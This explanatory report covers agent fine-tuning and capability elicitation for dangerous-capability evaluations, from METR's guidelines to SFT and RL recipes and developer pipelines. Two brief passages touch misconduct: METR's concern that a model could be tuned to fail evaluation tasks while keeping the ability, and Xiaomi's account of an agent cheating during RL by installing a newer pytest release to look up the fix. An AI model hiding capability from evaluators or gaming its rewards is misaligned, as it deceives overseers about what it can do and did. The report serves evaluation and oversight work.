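# How much outside agent fine-tuning still adds to frontier AI models

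## What evaluators hope to gain by training a model as an agent

Agent fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on tasks that it must carry out step by step with tools, such as repairing a program or searching a company's files. AI developers do it to make their products more useful. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, train a model a little further before the test to find out what it could do beyond what the released version can. They call any effort to make a model show its full capability in a test "elicitation", which includes better prompts and tools as well as training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. However, developers now do a great deal of agent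 training themselves before release, and it is an open question how much an outside team can still add.

### One task from prompt to result

An agent is a language model run in a loop. It uses a tool, reads the result and repeats until the task is done. For example, an agent might be given a Python library that counts the days between two dates and fails one of its forty tests, and told to fix the library so that all of them pass.

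The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, runs its commands. The scaffold sends the model the instruction, a description of the available tools (here only a command line) and the exact format for writing a command. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and then the command that starts the tests. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it in an isolated copy of the library and adds the output to the model's next input. The output shows that the library counts 366 days in the year 1900. The model opens the relevant file and finds a line that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It rewrites the line to exclude century years unless they are divisible by 400. It runs the tests again, forty tests pass, and it writes the command that ends the task. A grading script then runs a few tests that were withheld from the model, including one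 for the year 2000, and records a success.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, with the reasoning, commands and outputs in order. This one contains five actions, but real ones can be much longer. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a model trained on sessions of up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

### Why train a model before testing it

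Testing a released model shows what it does today, but the model may change. Its developer keeps improving it, and customers may train it too. Applied Compute, for instance, sells a service for fine-tuning Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone who has the weights, through an open release or theft, can train the model without asking. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

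METR (2024), a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built its elicitation guidelines around this problem. METR points out that even if nobody can steal or retrain the weights, many users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and an evaluator can hardly put an upper limit on what they will find. METR also worried that a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do if the evaluator actively works on the model.

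The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency, along with the best available scaffold. The evaluator then runs the model on a set of development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by how easily further work would fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator fixes spurious failures even in the final test, or counts the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to train real failures away on the development tasks but does not correct them in the final test. METR also describes an intermediate category, tradeoffs, where a change that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. For example, checking every step may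 help an agent succeed on a short task but use up its budget on a long one.

METR said that these were reasoned guesses and that it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups. Its *autonomy evals guide* adds that the method gives too low a figure if an easily removable weakness never shows up as a recognisable failure, and too high a figure if the evaluator dismisses real failures as spurious.

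No evaluator can try everything, so METR proposed a safety margin. Under the example protocol that accompanies its guidelines (METR, 2024), the evaluator measures a score, adds the improvement that later elicitation might plausibly bring, and compares the total with the threshold at which precautions are due. Suppose a developer has promised tighter security once a model can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model solves 38%. With a margin of five points, the developer may carry on as before, but a margin of fifteen would require the tighter security. The right margin depends on the decision, since publishing the weights lets anybody fine-tune the model, while keeping them on a well-guarded server does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* argued for a similar "safety buffer" after surveying enhancements such as prompting,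 tool use and fine-tuning. Some of these improved benchmark scores as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have, at less than 1% of the cost.

Outside agent fine-tuning is one way to measure the margin, because evaluators can train the model now and see how much its score changes. Developers were slow to adopt the most demanding version of this idea, which is to train and test a separate copy of the model for each dangerous ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, found in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and he saw limited evidence that OpenAI was following through.

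### Two ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce, token by token, good trajectories collected from people or from another model. Given the text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss that training reduces as ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x), where x is the text so far, y the correct continuation and θ the weights. The loss is one bit when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9. SFT is simple and works well for anything a demonstration can show clearly, such as the format of a command, but it ties the model to its examples. Redwood Research's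 *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that a model would do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, in which case SFT on human work would understate what the model can do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks itself and updates it towards the attempts that score higher. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an RL task as an environment, an instruction and a check; in the example above, these are the isolated copy of the library, the request to fix it and the hidden tests. Typically, the model tries the same task several times, the check scores each attempt, and the update makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Nobody has to supply a solution, so the model can find methods that no demonstrator used. If every attempt fails and scores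 zero, the model has nothing to learn from, so trainers need tasks at which it sometimes succeeds. They also need a check they can trust. Unit tests are such a check for much of programming, but no equivalent exists for a legal chronology or an investment memo, and for such work Paper Instruments had to shape the reward task by task.

### Residual gain, headroom and latent capability

The basic measurement is a subtraction. If S(released) is the score of the model as its developer ships it and S(tuned) is its score after outside agent fine-tuning, the residual gain is

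G = S(tuned) − S(released),

with the scaffold, the tasks and the budget the same in both runs. Without that condition the subtraction mixes up different things. A team that trains a model and also gives it a better set of tools, or twice as many tokens per task, cannot credit the whole difference to the training.

RadixArk, for example, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, by RL on 1,200 tasks for 18 days on 144 graphics processors. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 5.6% to 12.0%. If both runs used the same scaffold and budget, G is 6.4 percentage points, though the gain sounds more dramatic when described as more than doubling the success rate. The same training raised the score on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 73.0% to 75.5%, a G of 2.5 points, and added 0.4 points on a text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test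 of expert knowledge. G is therefore specific to a combination of model, training run and set of tasks. An average can hide this, as with the 4.1 points that Paper Instruments gained across six benchmarks of office work by training the open model GLM-5.3 Flash.

Headroom is the largest gain that any feasible further training could produce. G is a lower estimate of it, since the team may have picked poor tasks or stopped too early. Clumsy training can damage a model and make G negative, but headroom is never below zero because one can always leave the model as it is. It is hard to know how far G falls short of headroom. METR uses a rule of thumb in its protocol: if a team at an AI developer cannot elicit much more in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that others will not get huge gains without a large effort. METR adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that progress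 in the field may later make a hard improvement easy.

Latent capability is narrower, covering only what a model could do after modest further training or better prompting but does not show when evaluators test it as released. Training can also teach a model something it could not do before, and both kinds of improvement raise S(tuned). Donoway and colleagues stress that the starting score does not separate them, because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. The amount of training needed is more informative. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared models straight from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) with fully fine-tuned versions, and found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap. Adjusting so few parameters can add little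 new knowledge, so much of the ability was probably already in the model. That result comes from models that had not been fine-tuned, and it may not carry over to a model whose developer has already trained it heavily as an agent.

### What a gain can consist of

A model can fail to repair the date library for quite different reasons, and training that removes any one of them has the same effect on G.

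- The model knows the fix but writes its command in the wrong format, so the scaffold finds nothing to execute. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to show why training mends this early: a format contains little information, so the loss drops quickly while the model picks it up and more slowly once the skill itself is at stake.
- The model declines. It may refuse on ethical grounds, claim that a language model cannot open files, or describe the repair and suggest that somebody else carry it out. METR counts all of these as spurious.
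- The model gives up with most of its budget unspent, or exempts every century year, submits without further checks and fails the hidden test for the year 2000. Training can make it more persistent and more careful.
- The model lacks something that the task requires. Hardly any current model is ignorant of the leap-year rule, but a model may well not understand an obscure file format or a difficult point of chemistry.

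Training gave access to a latent capability in the first two cases but had to supply a missing one in the last. Persistence and checking are harder to classify, partly because knowing when to stop is arguably a skill in itself. METR treats an unchecked submission as a spurious failure when there is budget to spare, but it lists giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff, along with sticking to a hopeless one, because a crude correction of either tends to produce the other.

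For an evaluator, the composition of a gain matters about as much as its size. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability using minimal data and compute, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. Many more people can therefore achieve a five-point gain that comes from ending refusals than one that took weeks of RL on specialist tasks. The easier gains are also the ones that a developer's own agent training is most likely to have produced before release.

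Views differ on how much room for improvement is left once a model's developer has trained it as an agent. One view is that the developer has already made most of the available gains. METR tentatively concluded from an experiment with GPT-4 that a model with competent agent fine-tuning is not easy to improve dramatically, though it still expected substantial headroom to remain. The other view is that even heavily trained models have plenty of room to improve. Its proponents can point to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which reports that further RL on Kimi K3 added 5 to 6 points on many coding benchmarks. They can also point to *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which describes its large gains on an earlier Kimi model as a challenge to the idea of a "post-training ceiling".

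## Large gains on chat models and small open models

Researchers began to fine-tune chat models on agent trajectories in 2023. The models' developers had hardly trained them to use tools, and the gains were often very large. Small open models still show similar gains. These results are the natural baseline for judging how much outside training adds to a model that its developer has already trained as an agent.

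### The first experiments

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) gave six models a Google search tool and tested them on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several sources. The training data was 500 trajectories in which GPT-4 had reached the right answer. Before training, each model was given a prompt with a few solved examples, and afterwards it needed none. The share of correct answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

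Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more. This holds in relative terms (77% for Llama-2-7B, 25% for GPT-3.5) but is less clear in percentage points, since the smallest gain, 5.6 points, went to a 34B model that had started well below GPT-3.5. The models differed more clearly in how much data they needed. GPT-3.5 reached about 35% with only 100 trajectories and improved little after 200, whereas the Llama models could not learn the format from 100 or 200 and needed 500 to produce reasonable scores. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training all the weights of Llama-2-7B instead raised its score to 30.2%, so LoRA had missed about a quarter of the gain.

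In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the chat versions of Llama 2 on attempts at six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. GPT-4 made most of the attempts. The team kept 1,866 of them, requiring a perfect score except in web navigation, where perfect runs were too rare. They mixed these attempts with ordinary chat data at a ratio of one to four. On ALFWorld, the 70B model's success rate rose from 6% to 86%, higher than GPT-4's 78%.

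Most of the eighty-point gain probably did not come from new abilities. The untuned model mostly failed in elementary ways. It repeated the same action or issued actions that did not exist, and in one case it told the user to write the function call it was supposed to correct. After the same training, the 7B model reached 84% on ALFWorld, one task fewer than the 70B model on a 50-task test. If the training had needed to supply much reasoning ability, the tenfold difference in size should have mattered more. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 already had the abilities and that the training activated them.

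The gains were also smaller on tasks outside the training set. The 70B model improved from 0.6% to 3.8% on WebArena, which uses realistic websites, and from 37.5 to 41.6 on HotpotQA. It improved much more on a collection of simple computer tasks, from 0.7% to 60.7%. For the smaller models, the trajectories hardly contributed to this transfer. On a combined index of six unfamiliar tasks, the 7B model rose from 0.38 to 0.67 with the full mixture and to 0.64 with chat data alone. Training on trajectories alone lowered its score to 0.09. The trajectories added much only at 70B, where the index was 1.40 with the mixture and 0.98 with chat data alone.

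### From hundreds of trajectories to thousands

Researchers then turned to software repair and a test called SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and no other test breaks.

Several teams started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained to write code but which could barely work as an agent. Papers in this field often give only the final score, so the untuned model's score has to come from elsewhere. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 6.2% in OpenHands, a widely used scaffold, and *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists 9.0% in a simpler one.

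*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 practice tasks from real projects. Training on just 491 successful trajectories brought the model to 20.6% in OpenHands. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used 3,321 successful trajectories from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached 34.4%. *SWE-smith* (2025) made tasks far more cheaply by planting bugs in working code. It produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and the model trained on its data reached 40.2%.

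The twenty-point gap between the published SWE-Gym and SWE-smith scores probably comes more from the trajectories, both their number and the strength of the model that produced them, than from SWE-smith's additional tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the two task collections under the same training procedure and found SWE-smith's slightly worse, despite its much greater size. More trajectories help, but with diminishing returns. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), a 7B model scored 13.0% after training on 574 trajectories and 22.8% after training on 16,639, a gain of less than ten points from 29 times as much data.

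### One recipe from start to finish

Song and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.2% to 61.4% and published the whole procedure, which is typical of how outside teams now train agents.

The team first collected attempts at coding tasks from two stronger open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, which acted as teachers. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, and each came with an isolated copy of a project and its tests. The team ran between 3 and 12 attempts at each task, giving the teachers a command line, a file editor and a way to submit. It blocked two commands that display a project's history, because the history can contain the real fix.

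The team then filtered out failed attempts, attempts with commands that the scaffold could not parse, and the longest 5% or so of the successes, which risked exhausting the memory of the training machines. It also dropped every problem that the teachers had solved on every attempt, on the theory that a model learns little from easy cases. This left 12,567 of about 35,000 successful attempts from three of the collections. The final set contained nothing from SWE-smith. Selecting by difficulty raised the score by 3.6 points compared with using a random sample of the successes.

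The model then learned to imitate the surviving trajectories by SFT. A trajectory mixes text that the teacher wrote with text that the tools returned, and only the teacher's text is worth imitating. In the example of the date library, the model should learn to write the command that runs the tests, but there is no point in teaching it to predict the forty lines of test results that come back. The trainers therefore mask the tool outputs, which means leaving them out of the loss:

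L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the teacher wrote that token and 0 if a tool returned it. The tool outputs stay in the context, so the model still learns to use them when choosing its next command. Training went through the data five times, which presumably explains the paper's figure of about 60,000 training instances. The score rose to 57.8%. Most of the gain came early, and the last fifth of the data added little.

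RL came last, with four attempts at each problem and a reward of 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise. At first, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of budget, often because the model kept writing and rerunning its own tests without submitting. These attempts received no reward, even though roughly a quarter of them had fixed the bug. Rewards fell and training eventually collapsed. The team fixed this by submitting the agent's work automatically when the budget ran out and giving half the reward if it passed. With that change, RL raised the score from 57.8% to 61.4%. The resulting model also works for longer, running tests and revising its code more often before it submits.

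Imitation supplied 51.6 of the 55.2 points, and RL the other 3.6. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the untuned model scored 6.2% in OpenHands and the tuned model scored 61.4% in a slimmed-down version of it. But the untuned model scored only 9.0% in a quite different scaffold, so the change of scaffold can hardly explain much of a gain this large. Song and colleagues also report a score of 70.8%, but they made eight attempts at each problem and had another model choose among them, so that score does not match the untuned model's budget.

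### Models of 2 to 30 billion parameters

Han and colleagues applied a similar recipe to two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Their main change was to the demonstrations. At each step the teacher proposed several actions, and a checker given the location of the planted bug chose the one that made the most progress. This made the trajectories shorter, with less aimless searching, and raised the 4B model's score after SFT from 33.6% to 37.8%. RL raised the 4B model's score to 38.9% and the 30B model's from 59.2% to 63.5%.

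RL, though, improved the 4B model only when the reward combined the tests with a second model's grade of how sensibly the agent had gone about the task. When the reward depended only on the tests, the model ended at 36.2%, slightly worse than before RL.

Han and colleagues give no untuned score for either model. Other teams measured the instruction-tuned version of the 30B model at 17.6% and 22.0%, which puts its gain at 41 to 46 points. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, which reported the 22.0% figure, raised the same model to 64.0% with different data, so a large gain does not depend on one team's method. The 4B model's gain is harder to estimate. The closest related model with a known score is Qwen3-8B, at 8.0% to 9.8%. If the 4B model started no higher than that, it gained at least 29 points.

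The figures for Qwen3-8B come from *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The team trained an 8B agent for software repair, programming exercises and customer service together. It scored 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, again almost entirely through SFT, which alone reached 38.2%. The team kept trajectories whose fix failed the tests, because removing them made a negligible difference at their scale. This suggests that the model was learning how to work through a software project more than how to find the right fix.

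Wang and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen3-8B and compared their agent with Alibaba's released version, so strictly speaking they measured the difference between two ways of finishing the same model, not a residual gain. The comparison is still useful because it covers several skills. Measured against the better of the released model's two modes on each test, their agent was ahead by 29.6 points on software repair, 16.5 on both programming exercises and airline customer service, and 11.5 on retail customer service. On BFCL, a test of calling functions correctly, it led by only 3.3 points (71.5 against 68.2). The released model was evidently already good at function calling, and the test may also leave little room for improvement, since the best of the much larger models in the comparison scored 77.8.

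*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) aims to get more out of expert trajectories than imitation does. At each step of a trajectory, the model being trained proposes its own next action. If the proposal differs from the expert's action, training makes the expert's action more likely relative to it. On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, SFT raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 16.5% to 21.7%, while the new method raised it to 41.4%. RL reached about the same score (40.0%), but the new method had a fraction of the cost. The method depends on a first round of SFT. Without it, two smaller models scored zero on a test of tool use because the scaffold could not parse any of their output.

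The starting score of 16.5% looks suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues tested the older and slightly smaller Qwen3-8B on the same retail tasks, and it scored between 35.7% and 45.2% with no outside training. Chen and Yuille call their starting model "Base", which might mean it had no chat training, and their set-up may also have suited it badly. In either case, some of the 24.9-point gain may only have restored what the released model could already do in a more favourable test.

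### The gains side by side

Few of these papers describe what agent training the starting model had already received, so the entries for the Qwen models are inferred from their untuned scores. All scores are percentages. WebShop-style tasks are left out because they are scored by reward. A range means that other teams measured the starting score.

| Source | Starting model | Prior agent training | Outside training data | Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
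|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat | None known | 500 GPT-4 trajectories | HotpotQA | 14.8 | 26.2 | 11.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None known | 500 GPT-4 trajectories | HotpotQA | 31.4 | 39.2 | 7.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-2-70B chat | None known | 1,866 trajectories, mostly GPT-4's, plus chat data | ALFWorld | 6.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-2-70B chat | None known | As above | WebArena (not trained on) | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
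| *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Little | 491 trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| *R2E-Gym* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Little | 3,321 Claude trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2–9.0 | 34.4 | 25–28 |
| *SWE-smith* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Little | Trajectories on planted bugs | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2–9.0 | 40.2 | 31–34 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Little | 12,567 trajectories from two open models, then RL | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 |
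| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Little | Claude and MiniMax trajectories, then RL | SWE-bench Verified | Probably under 10 | 38.9 | About 29 or more |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Some tool use | As above | SWE-bench Verified | 17.6–22.0 | 63.5 | 41–46 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Some tool use | About 66,000 software examples plus tool-use data, then RL | SWE-bench Verified | 9.8 | 39.4 | 29.6 |
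| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Some tool use | As above | BFCL | 68.2 | 71.5 | 3.3 |
| Chen and Yuille | Qwen3.5-9B | Unclear | Expert trajectories and the model's own mistakes | τ-bench retail | 16.5 | 41.4 | 24.9 |

Part of these gains comes from learning one particular interface. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of the available actions, and the mid-sized model from *AgentTuning* fell from 61.2 to 4.4 or lower on a shopping task. Newer models that Gu and colleagues trained themselves also scored lower under the new names but often stayed above their untuned versions, so some of the gain carries over.

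Almost all the large gains started from scores below 25%, which a model's developer can raise itself. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Alibaba's coding version of its general 30B model, scores 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified with no outside training. A team starting from that version would need only about 12 more points to match the 63.5% that Han and colleagues reached from the general model.

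## How developers now train models to act as agents

Alibaba's coding model does well on SWE-bench Verified without outside fine-tuning because Alibaba had already trained it for this kind of work. Developers of large models now generally do such training in three stages. They add agent trajectories to the later part of general training, then train the model to imitate selected trajectories, and finally run RL on tasks that a program or another model can grade.

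Most of what outsiders know about these stages comes from the developers' technical reports, which leave a lot out. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, reviewed the reports on five model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All five put synthetic data at the core of agent RL, but none of the developers released the data or described in detail how they made it.

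### Agent data before fine-tuning begins

Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, but the developer chooses the text to teach particular skills. Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025) gives an unusually detailed breakdown for a two-billion-parameter model. Its training text included 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories, a little under 2% of the total. Of these, 70 billion came from writing and running code and 60 billion from research tasks. Another 25 billion were ordinary reasoning that a language model had rewritten into fixed phases of analysis, planning, action, reflection and summary. The 20 billion tokens of mathematics alone contained 1.38 million trajectories, about a hundred times as many as Song and colleagues used to teach Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to repair software.

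The Tencent team found that the rewritten reasoning improved results on agent benchmarks. The finished model also did much better on agent tasks than other models of its size. That comparison is weaker evidence for mid-training, because the models differ in many other ways.

Larger developers have also adopted agentic mid-training. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a search agent that went through this stage before agentic fine-tuning, on data from a fully automatic pipeline. *K2-Horizon* (2026) goes further by covering ordinary jobs. One of its pipelines starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working set of tools for it. The pipeline then maps how the tools depend on each other (a booking tool might need the flight number that a search tool returns) and creates tasks by tracing paths through the map, so no task can require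 a tool that does not exist. Another pipeline turns entries from O\*NET, a catalogue of occupations and their tasks, into workplace requests that an agent must carry out with tools. The resulting trajectories were used in mid-training.

### Demonstrations with invented tools

The next stage is SFT, the method behind most of the large outside gains. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how to produce the demonstrations in bulk. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to create over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by combining different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each agent with criteria for success.

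The team generated each trajectory by having one model play the user and another program simulate the tools. The simulator tracked the effects of each action, so that a cancelled order stayed cancelled, and introduced random failures. A judge model then checked each trajectory against the criteria, and only those that passed went into the training set. The pipeline could produce tens of thousands of examples. For programming, where simulated results would be too unreliable, the team ran real code in isolated environments.

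Zeng and colleagues used 1,866 trajectories from six kinds of task, so the difference in variety is at least as large as the difference in number. Variety matters because demonstrations become outdated. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* argues that SFT datasets are so closely tied to specific tool versions that models trained on them generalise poorly once the tools change, and gives this as a reason to prefer RL.

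Some developers also write demonstrations to fix particular weaknesses. For *Motif 3* (2026), a model with 314 billion parameters, Motif Technologies first trained a preliminary version and looked for capabilities it lacked. The company produced new examples aimed at those failures, especially at the decisions in a trajectory where the agent tended to go wrong, and then trained again from the pretrained model on the enlarged set. Before an evaluator starts, the developer has already done a round of work close to what METR asks of evaluators, which is to sort an agent's failures and try to train them away.

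### Comparing attempts within a group

A common RL method for agents is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes G separate attempts at the same task, and the check gives attempt i a reward Rᵢ. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward to obtain what RL researchers call the advantage of the attempt:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

The update raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a loss that, for a single task, comes to

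L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ mᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ,ₜ | q, xᵢ,₁, …, xᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here q is the task, xᵢ,ₜ is the token at position t in attempt i, and N is the number of tokens in the whole group. The factor rᵢ,ₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that produced the attempts, and it corrects for the difference between the two. The mask mᵢ,ₜ leaves out tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. The limits were initially 0.2 and 5. Apart from these corrections, the formula is the SFT loss with a weight on each attempt, which can be negative.

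Suppose the model makes four attempts at the date library. Each time, after changing the leap-year rule, it has a 25% chance of testing the year 2000 and otherwise submits without testing. In one attempt it tests, notices its mistake and passes. In the other three it submits without testing and fails. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

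To see what this does to the one decision, treat it as a single token with two options and write the chance of testing as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where training adjusts z. Increasing z raises log p at a rate of 1 − p = 0.75 and changes log(1 − p) at a rate of −p = −0.25. Averaged over the four attempts, the push on z is

(0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)) / 4 = 0.1875

With a step size of 1, z goes from −1.10 to −0.91 and the chance of testing rises from 25% to about 29%. The three failures contributed a quarter of the increase in z by making immediate submission less likely. After enough tasks on which testing helps, the model will test nearly every time.

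When all the attempts pass, every advantage is zero, just as when all of them fail, and Xiaomi throws such groups away. For the mathematics and logic tasks in Kimi K2's training, Moonshot used the SFT version's success rate to select problems of moderate difficulty in advance. Its formula also differs somewhat. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* minimises the average of

(Rᵢ − R̄ − τ log(p_θ(yᵢ | q) / p_old(yᵢ | q)))²

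where yᵢ is the whole attempt, R̄ is the group's average reward and p_old is the probability before the update. The square is zero when the attempt's log-probability has changed by exactly its advantage divided by τ, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. The comparison within the group is the same.

### Environments, graders and harnesses

The formula for the update is simple, and developers put most of their effort into the tasks. In *MiMo-V2.6*, each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 in total. A typical attempt ran 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Programming made up 68% of the mix, visual design 13%, general tool use 12% and cybersecurity 4%. The programming tasks came from GitHub, requests by Xiaomi employees, existing code that agents turned into new exercises, public collections and commercial vendors.

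Xiaomi worked hard to check that the rewards were right. For the programming tasks, a coding agent tried each one four times, and a second agent read the results to see whether the tests accepted wrong solutions or rejected correct ones. Where a reference solution existed, the team reran the tests eight times to catch unstable ones. It also had to stop the model from cheating. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and looked up the answer there. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted leftover files that could reveal solutions, and used a dedicated agent to search for remaining loopholes until it found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run.

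A sloppy fix can pass the same tests as a careful one, so for most programming tasks another agent, the grader, compared the attempts in each group and moved credit towards the better solutions. If two of four attempts pass and the grader rates one of them half as good as the other, the better one's advantage rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 and the other's falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. In a trial without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate.

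Xiaomi also trained with several small harnesses that differed in their tools, prompts and handling of context, to avoid the dependence on one interface that Gu and colleagues had found. The model's average score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses it had not trained with, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The gap between its scores in these harnesses and in the familiar ones also narrowed. These results suggest that at least some of what the model learned was not specific to one interface.

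Other developers describe a similar approach in less detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a pipeline for generating agent tasks at scale substantially improved how well the model generalises and follows instructions in interactive settings. *GLM-5* (2026) introduces asynchronous RL, which lets the model learn continuously from long and varied tasks. The same team trained its earlier model, GLM-4.5, as an agent through repeated self-distillation and rewards for the final outcome. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds joint RL on text and images, and a system in which the model divides a task among agents working in parallel.

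The number of environments has grown quickly. Kimi K2's infrastructure could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. For Kimi K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million environments from 1.5 million different starting images during training and evaluation, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. RL produced nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort. A final round of training combined them into the single model that anyone fine-tuning Kimi K3 now starts from.

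### What the RL stage adds and costs

Xiaomi published scores from throughout its RL run, which show how much that stage contributed. On DeepSWE, the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, went from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller one, Flash, went from 48.7 to 65.7. These gains of 14 and 17 points came on top of agent mid-training and a short round of SFT. An outside team fine-tuning the model before RL could have achieved some of these gains itself, but the released model already includes them, so a team starting there has to find other improvements. The scores rose steadily with spending, so a longer run might have added more.

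The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, 44% went on generating attempts, about the same on updating the model, and the rest on grading. By comparison, RadixArk's 18-day run on 144 processors would cost about $125,000 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

RL's size relative to pretraining depends on whether one counts tokens or money. The 30 updates Xiaomi charts used between 80 and 110 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 30 trillion in Pro's pretraining. But each token takes far more processor time in RL, because the model has to generate it within a very long context and the processors can sit idle while tools respond. By a rough estimate, RL cost about a quarter as much as pretraining. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about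 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would cost roughly $10 million if a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Either assumption could easily be off by a factor of two.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5

Developers of closed models say much less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) states that the company trained GPT-5 on real-world coding tasks together with early testers at startups and larger companies. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model for coding products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and its own Codex CLI. The announcement does not give the number of tasks or environments, or the amount of compute used for RL.

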